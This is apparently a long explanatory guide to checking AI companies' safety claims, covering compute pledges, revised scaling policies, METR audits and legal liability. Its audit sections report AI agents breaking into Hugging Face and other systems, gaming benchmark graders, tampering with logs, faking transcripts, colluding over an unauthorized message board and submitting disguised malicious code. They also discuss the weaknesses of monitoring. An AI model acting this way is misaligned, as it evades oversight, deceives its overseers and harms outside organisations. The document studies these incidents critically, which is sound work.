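In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the work 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The promise was unusually checkable because it had a number, a purpose and a deadline. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20%.

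OpenAI promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If it had secured 100 units by then, it owed 20 units in all, or about 4 by May 2024 at an even pace. It could have given less at first and more later without breaking the promise. If its total supply later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 units would be only 2% of it. Many people probably took the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had, for as long as the team existed.

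So Fortune's report didn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, which ran until 2027. But OpenAI had dissolved the team after less than a year, which made it much harder to believe that it would keep the promise, and it published no figures showing that alignment work elsewhere in the company had received the promised amount of computing power. A quarterly record of the computing hours assigned to that work would have shown whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Without one, the best available evidence came from people who had asked for the computing power and been refused.

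### Anthropic's promise to pause

Checking whether a company has changed a written promise is easier if someone kept the old version. The most useful parts to compare are the verb, the condition that triggers the promise, and the exceptions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs before it trains or releases more capable models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its progress outran its ability to follow the required safety procedures. That version made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A revision in October 2024 added a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability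 without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer concluded that Anthropic had moved from a commitment to pause unilaterally toward "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do. Earlier versions also allowed safeguards to depend on competitors, but only as an exception.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the change to Time magazine by arguing that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors went ahead. This is a reasonable argument if a pause by one company would simply hand the lead to less careful ones. The reviewers' objection is that every company can make it. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges. If each company will pause only when the others do, none of them has to go first, and the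 pledges may never have any effect. (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same finding, but took it from the index.)

Anthropic changed its promise, which isn't the same as breaking it. No public evidence shows that the company had reached the point where the old policy would have required a pause, though outsiders couldn't easily tell if it had. In their November 2026 statement, the critics accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is hard to defend, since Anthropic published the new policy and a founder discussed it with a national magazine.

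Amodei seemed to make a new promise in his November essay. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no exception for competitors, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so an outsider could never show that they had broken it.

### The six-week delay of November 2026

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was meant to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment".

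Some reporters confused this with other delays. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited the use of one model inside the company. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes both passages but applies the six-week delay to the model's public release. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes the training delay correctly, although its headline refers to the release. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) lists the delayed training and the postponed launches separately. The difference matters because customers can see when a model is released but not when its training starts.

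| Part of the claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Amodei announced a delay on 30 November | The essay and that day's news coverage |
| Training will not start before January | Very little at the time, though Anthropic could later publish the dates, and a suspiciously early release would raise questions |
| Anthropic had planned to start in November | Nothing, unless it shows a schedule from before the decision |
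| The reason was security and alignment | Whether the promised improvements appear, but not whether they were the reason |
| No particular incident prompted it | Only whether evidence of one comes out later |

The biggest gap in the public record is the original schedule. Large technical projects often run late. If Anthropic had been short of chips, or its data hadn't been ready, training might have slipped to January anyway, and Amodei could have written the same announcement. Anthropic would then have given up nothing by delaying. An internal plan with a November date would rule out some of these explanations, and evaluators with inside access might be able to see such a plan.

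The motive is just as hard to establish. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and prominent critics had just accused it of using safety as a brand. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, but that doesn't show that Amodei wrote the essay to raise the share price. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much, although rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption were also circulating that weekend.

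A slowdown across the industry could also benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's September essay called for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. But in November Anthropic postponed its own training without waiting for other companies, which gave competitors a chance to catch up. The postponement is some evidence of sincerity, if Anthropic had really planned to train earlier.

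The other measures Amodei announced are easier to check. He said Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as alignment and security. Former colleagues or public job profiles could give a rough idea of whether this happened. The company also named outside organizations that it has given "employee-like access", including the evaluation group METR, and they can say whether they have it. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model helps develop the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days.

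Mowshowitz (2026) fairly summarizes the wider record in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious. A reporter could write, "Anthropic says it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It has not published the original schedule."

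### What former employees and leaked documents add

People who have worked at a company can report what it left out of its publications. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded leaks and press reports, so that each company would control its own score. The result was that OpenAI came first in a study of evidence up to the end of 2024, the year in which Fortune reported that it had starved its own safety team of computing power. (OpenAI did lose the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, as did all but two of the companies.)

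Employees are most reliable about what they saw themselves. A researcher whose managers kept refusing requests for computing power can attest to the refusals, but may not know what share of the company's total the team received and can only guess at the managers' reasons. Several people from one team are better witnesses than one, but they may have formed their view together over months of shared frustration.

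People who resign over safety are also likely to be the most worried members of staff, while those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month, so he soon had a professional interest in OpenAI looking worse. His account could still be true, and it matched what the anonymous sources told Fortune. Shares can bias former employees in the other direction, because someone who has left Anthropic but still owns its stock may lose money by criticizing the company.

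Leaked documents don't depend on a source's memory, but whoever leaked them chose which ones to pass on. A draft may never have become policy, and an email may be missing its reply. Leaks are strongest when the documents are signed and the company later acknowledges them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. The signature doesn't prove he had read every clause, but OpenAI confirmed that the terms existed when it dropped them and released former employees from them.

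When agreements like these make employees risk their savings by speaking, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the company is safe. In its safety index, the institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblower policies, and its reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had track records that didn't match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing the company. They found no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that staff are content or that they are afraid to speak.

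Before relying on a former employee, a reporter should ask what the person saw directly, when they left, who employs them now, whether they hold shares, and what they signed when leaving. Asking for a document from the time also helps, because a 2023 message complaining about a refused request is better evidence than a 2026 memory of the refusal.

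## What auditors with inside access can and cannot confirm

Scorecards built from public documents miss whatever a company keeps private. External auditors, outsiders who examine a company's claims with some access to non-public material, can check more. In 2026 they corrected or qualified several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements. But the companies largely decided what the auditors could see and publish, so readers have to take much of the result on trust. Access to a company's offices also doesn't give auditors access to the classified networks where its customers run the models.

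Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. Its work is the closest thing to an audit that these companies have had, though METR has said it never meant to claim it had audited anyone.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, its own assessment of its models' dangers and its safeguards. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) as low for the models it had by 15 July. In February it had called this risk "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The increase makes the rating a little more believable, because a company that only wanted to reassure people would have kept the old one.

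Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The main argument is that the models probably can't do serious harm in secret, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed if it affects a model's behavior in most situations. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is harder to find, but Anthropic expects little harm from it. If a model were misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely" in the worst case, where the misalignment is hidden and present in most situations.

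These claims are judgments about behavior that nobody has seen, so an auditor can't confirm them the way one could confirm the date of an authorization. An auditor can still check whether the evidence justifies the company's confidence and whether the company left out contrary evidence. Anthropic itself lists some weaknesses, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would make their good behavior in tests weaker evidence.

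### What METR concluded

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

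METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. But it based that judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

METR's reason for agreeing matters because capabilities change quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model that has harmful aims, can carry them out, and gets past the safeguards. A trusting reader who gives each of these a 10% chance gets a total risk of 0.1%. A doubtful reader who gives harmful aims and failed safeguards a 50% chance each, but the capability only 0.4%, also gets 0.1%. If the next model is certainly capable, the trusting reader's estimate rises to 1% and the doubtful reader's to 25%. METR is closer to the doubtful reader, so its agreement applies to the models of July 2026 and provides little evidence about stronger ones.

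METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk. A "low" result isn't strong evidence if the method would probably have produced it even if the risk were higher. Citing the October review as "METR agrees that the risk is low" leaves out most of what METR found.

METR (2026) had published a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic claim. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of the model's users and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by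 evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

In both cases, METR thought Anthropic had reached the right conclusion but had not shown enough to support it. Separating the two judgments is useful to a checker because a company can easily quote the agreement and leave out the criticism.

### What the public version left out

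Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review has no redactions, but readers still can't see the examples because they appear only in Anthropic's internal report.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples of what its monitoring missed, since they could help someone evade it. But the omission favored the company, because someone who read only the public version would think too highly of its monitoring. Readers learned which way to adjust their view when METR mentioned the omission, but they still can't tell how far, because the number and seriousness of the examples aren't public.

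A second gap concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, particularly as Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But most readers would have thought Anthropic was much more certain than it was.

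METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) than it had for the misalignment review. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Auditors with deep access may be unable to publish some of their best evidence. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. This reason is believable, but it could apply to almost anything about how a company trains its models.

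Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. As Brinsa recounts, the team said that 1.3 times or three times the old pace wouldn't have surprised it either. The benchmark evidence gave a figure of about 1.9, but this ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficult the tasks were. METR relied on redacted evidence as well as the benchmarks, and acknowledged that readers had to depend on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

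METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. Readers usually can't tell this when a company edits its own report.

### An incident that OpenAI reported about itself

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account, the agents did this to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

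OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to the opening of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the data had gaps.

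The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, and the investigators found that stealing solutions was probably not their main aim. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorized message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

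OpenAI's summary wasn't exactly false, but an engineer who relied on it might have fixed the wrong problem. OpenAI could have concentrated on protecting the answers if the agents had only wanted those. It would need a different remedy for agents that can already cheat but still break into another company to find out how they will be graded.

The investigation had serious limits, most of which METR disclosed. It focused on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as part of the incident, although the activity began earlier and continued afterwards. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Mowshowitz.

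The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. Nobody could therefore repeat the episode under slightly different conditions to test the explanation of the motive, so that finding is less certain than the finding that the agents used a message board, which is documented in the records.

There were far too many records for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6, another OpenAI model, to analyze them. In one failure METR described, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model that summarized the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The records themselves weren't fully reliable, because agents had faked about 7% of the transcripts examined, according to noze.

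According to The Decoder, METR argued in July that companies should systematically log such incidents and investigate, ideally through independent researchers, how training had produced the motives behind the worst ones. In the August investigation, OpenAI reportedly limited the team to a fixed list of questions that did not include how training had produced the motives.

### What decides how much an audit is worth

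METR's terms varied widely between projects. In September, for instance, METR (2026) summarized a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 based mainly on information Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR then approved the final text. The table compares that project with the others and with the team METR has had inside Anthropic since October.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
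|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, August | Transcripts, mostly from one week, during six days on site | Redact it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and 10 business days of access to the model | Review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it |
| Research speed, November | Internal metrics and interviews over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information |
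| Team inside Anthropic, since October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Redact it within set categories, but not veto it |

A report without redactions may mean only that the auditor hadn't seen much that the company wanted to hide. The misalignment review was published without redactions, but it was done with very little access. The study of research speed was done with much better access, and most of its best evidence was redacted.

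Anthropic wrote the claims that METR reviewed, and METR's two reviews of the August risk report each covered one section. The Next Web argued that the most serious disclosure was in a different section, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed there that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make such weapons had not been running on contractors' chats for about 11 months. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but a reader who saw that METR had reviewed the report might assume that METR had checked this section too.

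Preparing records for an outside auditor can uncover incidents that a company missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which led to the discovery of a fourth incident. Anthropic might never have found it if it hadn't had to hand over its records. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

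METR did the Mythos 5.1 assessment and the OpenAI investigation without payment. In a hostile blog post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR accepts valuable free use of the companies' models. METR valued what it used at OpenAI at about $400,000. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic, though he admits he can't prove an important link in that chain. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies".

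Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial conditions fairly well. Operational dependence is harder to avoid, because METR needs companies' permission to study their unreleased models. This doesn't show that METR has softened a finding, and a captured auditor wouldn't be expected to write "far from adequate". But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, so it hasn't yet had to tell the public that a company it works with was wrong about the risk itself.

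Some secrecy is unavoidable, but redactions do less damage if an outsider reads the missing passages and judges whether the company had good reason to remove them. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Readers still couldn't see the passages, but they didn't have to rely only on Anthropic's word that the cuts were reasonable.

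An auditor can confirm more with access to staff and raw logs. From a questionnaire, an auditor learns what the company thinks is true. Interviews are better because the auditor can follow up, and logs are better still, if the AI agents haven't faked them. An auditor is in the strongest position when it owns the records. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, ran its own tests of Mythos 5 and reported in August that the model had taken actions affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared more than two months later.

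Access to logs is of limited use to a small team. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. Six people each reading one transcript a minute would need almost 13 years of full-time work to finish them. Anthropic used Claude to go through them, just as METR used OpenAI's model at OpenAI. An auditor who relies on the audited company's own model should at least reread a random sample by hand or repeat the analysis with a competitor's model.

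If a company can veto reviews, the worst ones may never be published. Anthropic let the critical October review through, which is some evidence that it doesn't use its veto to block criticism. A better safeguard is to assess several companies together, because it would be obvious if one withdrew or blocked its part. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing companies together also makes it easier to check a company's claim to lead the others.

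### How a financial audit differs

Investors can get some use out of an accounting firm's opinion because of the rules around it, even though the audited company pays the firm and investors never see its working papers. The firm looks no better than METR on disclosure and worse on payment.

In a financial audit, accounting standards determine what the company has to report, and auditing standards determine how much evidence the auditor needs. The auditor can check the company's records by writing to banks and customers to confirm what they hold or owe. If managers refuse to hand over important evidence, the auditor has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. A listed company has to file the opinion with its accounts, and regulators can inspect the auditor's working papers and punish a careless audit firm. Despite these safeguards, financial audits miss large frauds.

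AI safety has no agreed standard for when the risk from misalignment counts as "low", so METR and Anthropic could use the word and mean different things. METR chose its own methods, and no regulator reviews the redacted evidence afterwards to check whether METR's conclusions were reasonable. The redactions are therefore a bigger problem than they would be in accounting, where somebody else can check the auditor.

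*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how AI audits differ. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The October review would be near the bottom of such a scale. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that its own review practices wouldn't be robust against a developer that tried to game them. Its reviews therefore protect readers against a company's honest mistakes and overconfidence much better than against a company that lies.

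### The White House Accord and evaluators inside the labs

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

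The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December may have to agree on the audit's scope with the company first and adapt to the standards later. It is also unclear how much access a company must give. Anthropic says the pledge is to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which its existing arrangement with METR might already satisfy.

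In January a company will be able to announce truthfully that it has an external auditor, but the public will learn very little from that if the company won't answer questions about the audit. A reporter can ask who the auditor is, which claims it will check, whether the company can veto or redact its findings, and whether the findings will be published.

In his September essay, Amodei made the more ambitious proposal that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. His November outline for legislation also included evaluators inside labs.

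Anthropic has started giving outside auditors inside access without waiting for other companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. METR is allowed to publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it also decides what belongs in those categories. Letting someone else settle disagreements about what belongs in them would be an improvement.

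Anthropic has compared METR's access to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges objects that bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. This is a fair objection to the current arrangement, though a law of the kind Amodei outlined in November could answer part of it. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of such evaluators.

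Access won't help much if evaluators test the wrong thing. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, and better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore underestimate what the company's agents can do, EconoTimes reports.

### What these arrangements don't reach

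An evaluator with an employee's access can see only what employees can see. Anthropic says its staff can't see the Pentagon's prompts, which would mean METR's team in Anthropic's offices can't either. An evaluator working with OpenAI's security-cleared staff might learn more, but would need a clearance and presumably the Pentagon's permission.

The monitoring that Anthropic describes in detail in the risk report is of its own internal use of its models, though the phrase "high-stakes settings" in the misalignment review's title could suggest that war is included. METR's agreement that the risk was low shouldn't be cited as a finding about how Claude behaves on military networks.

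The Accord's deadlines apply to companies' own safety teams and controls, and they don't require the Pentagon to let anyone examine its deployments. Much of the classified use has taken place through Microsoft and Palantir, which aren't among the six companies.

Safety auditors may also never look at some of the records they could access. Anthropic should have the logs of the Chinese espionage campaign, the billing records of the customers it cut off, and the original schedule for the training run it postponed in November. An auditor hired to examine safety controls might ask for the logs and perhaps the schedule, but has no reason to ask for the billing records unless someone adds the revenue claim to the audit's scope.

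For classified use, the customer holds the records. Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general could ask for them and check both what the company said about its model and what the Pentagon did with it.

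## What legal liability adds to a company's word

A company's word deserves more weight when a false statement would have consequences for the company. The claims in Amodei's statement of February 2026 carried fairly little legal risk, because most of them fall outside the laws that punish false statements or would be hard to sue over. A claim that Anthropic repeated in its S-1 eight months later deserves more weight, because if it is false, investors can sue without proving that the company lied on purpose.

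### Puffery, materiality and substantiation

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it as fact. A statement is material if it would probably matter to someone making a decision, such as a customer choosing a product or an investor buying a share. Substantiation is the evidence a company has for a claim when making it.

Pizza Hut's lawsuit against Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." illustrates the first two ideas. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a misleading factual claim when used with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't proved that the claim affected what anyone bought.

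Amodei's claims can be sorted in the same way.

| Claim in the statement | Fact or puffery? | Who might act on it | Substantiation to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on classified networks | Fact, though "frontier" and "deploy" are loose | Agencies choosing a supplier, perhaps investors | A dated record of its own deployment and a search for rivals' |
| Agencies use Claude "extensively" | The adverb is close to puffery, but the uses he lists are facts | Agencies and investors | Statements from agencies or contractors |
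| Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars | Fact | Investors | The calculation and the period it covers |
| Anthropic shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party | Fact, though blaming a sponsor takes judgment | Customers worried about misuse | Account logs and the grounds for blaming the party |
| Anthropic argued for strong export controls | Fact | Hardly any buyer | Published letters and testimony |
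| Claude will stay available "for as long as required" | A promise, deceptive only if Anthropic didn't mean it | The Pentagon | Internal plans from the time |

So very little of the statement is puffery. It carried little legal risk mainly because of who was speaking to whom, and about what.

### The rule on advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy it adopted in the 1980s, advertisers must have "a reasonable basis for advertising claims before they are disseminated". How much evidence is reasonable depends on the kind of claim, the harm a false one could do, and what experts in the field would expect, but an advertiser that says tests prove something must have those tests.

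Under this rule, a company can break the law by making a claim without good evidence, even if the claim later turns out to be true. Claims to be first are hard to support because they depend mostly on what rivals were doing. Anthropic could have searched public announcements for evidence, but it would have found Microsoft's GPT-4 deployment of May 2024. Reporters can follow the FTC's approach by asking a company what evidence it had when it published the claim.

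Penalties for a first offense are often small. The FTC typically obtains an order, which can last 20 years, telling the company to stop. A company that violates the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to get money back for customers by ruling that the agency couldn't use one of its main legal routes to do so.

The FTC probably could not use any of this against Amodei's statement, because he was arguing with the government about policy, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly than advertising. But the line between the two is unclear when a company describes its own conduct. In 1998 an activist named Marc Kasky sued Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions in its Asian factories. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 2002 that these were commercial speech, since Nike was describing its own business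 to potential customers. Nike settled for $1.5 million the next year, and no court ever decided whether its statements were true.

Anthropic would have taken a bigger risk by putting the same claims in a bid for government work. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly uses a material false statement to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. If a company's proposal to an agency makes a weaker claim than its blog, the proposal is more reliable.

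States have their own consumer protection laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over alleged misrepresentations about the safety of ChatGPT, according to MLex's *Florida AG sues OpenAI, Sam Altman alleging harm to children* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Chief executives may word claims more carefully if their own money is at stake.

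### What changes when a company sells shares

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, can apply to a material false statement in any medium, including a blog post, if the statement is connected to the trading of a company's shares. But investors who sue must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter, but it covers only registration statements such as an S-1. People who bought shares under the document can sue if it "contained an untrue statement of a material fact" when it took effect, or if it left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have good reason to ask for evidence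 before they let a claim into the document.

Investors can recover only what the false statement cost them. Suppose they buy 100 million shares at $50 and the price later falls to $40, but the company shows that $8 of the drop came from a general fall in the market. It owes $2 a share, or $200 million. It owes nothing if the falsehood had no effect on the price, which could easily be the case for a false claim about which company was first on a classified network.

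Adding "we believe" also changes what investors have to prove. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out something important about its basis, for example that it never looked into the question. Anthropic originally called the espionage campaign "what we believe is the first documented case" of its kind. Anyone challenging that wording would have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it, or had hidden how little it knew about earlier attacks.

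The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't vouch for the claims in a company's filings. On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic had to state that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff review such filings and send the company written questions, often asking it to support words like "first" or "leading". They don't normally check the answers against the company's records.

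### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is the law that most directly addresses safety claims. Since January 2026 it has barred developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

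The ban is narrow because of how SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which probably includes most of what the Pentagon does with Claude. The ban therefore hardly applies to Amodei's February 2026 statement, because its claims about being first on a classified network, giving up revenue, and stopping an espionage campaign aren't about catastrophic risk in this sense.

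Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low". If that rating had been false, the company could still have relied on an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. METR's review would help both Anthropic's defense and the prosecution, because METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence "far from adequate".

Legislators added the good-faith exception late in the process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 12 minutes. The penalty applies to each violation, but a company that size would probably worry more about the publicity.

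Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, but others can complain in public. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards were meant to keep models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. By the group's reading, the framework called for them on any model with high cybersecurity risk, a threshold GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that high cybersecurity risk did not trigger the safeguards by itself, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

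That reply points to a weakness in the law. A company writes its own framework, so it decides how precise its promises are. If two readings are plausible, the company can say it followed one of them in good faith. Checkers should therefore look for ambiguous conditions when a framework comes out, before the company has a reason to prefer one reading.

#### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments. The state says these statements were misleading because OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

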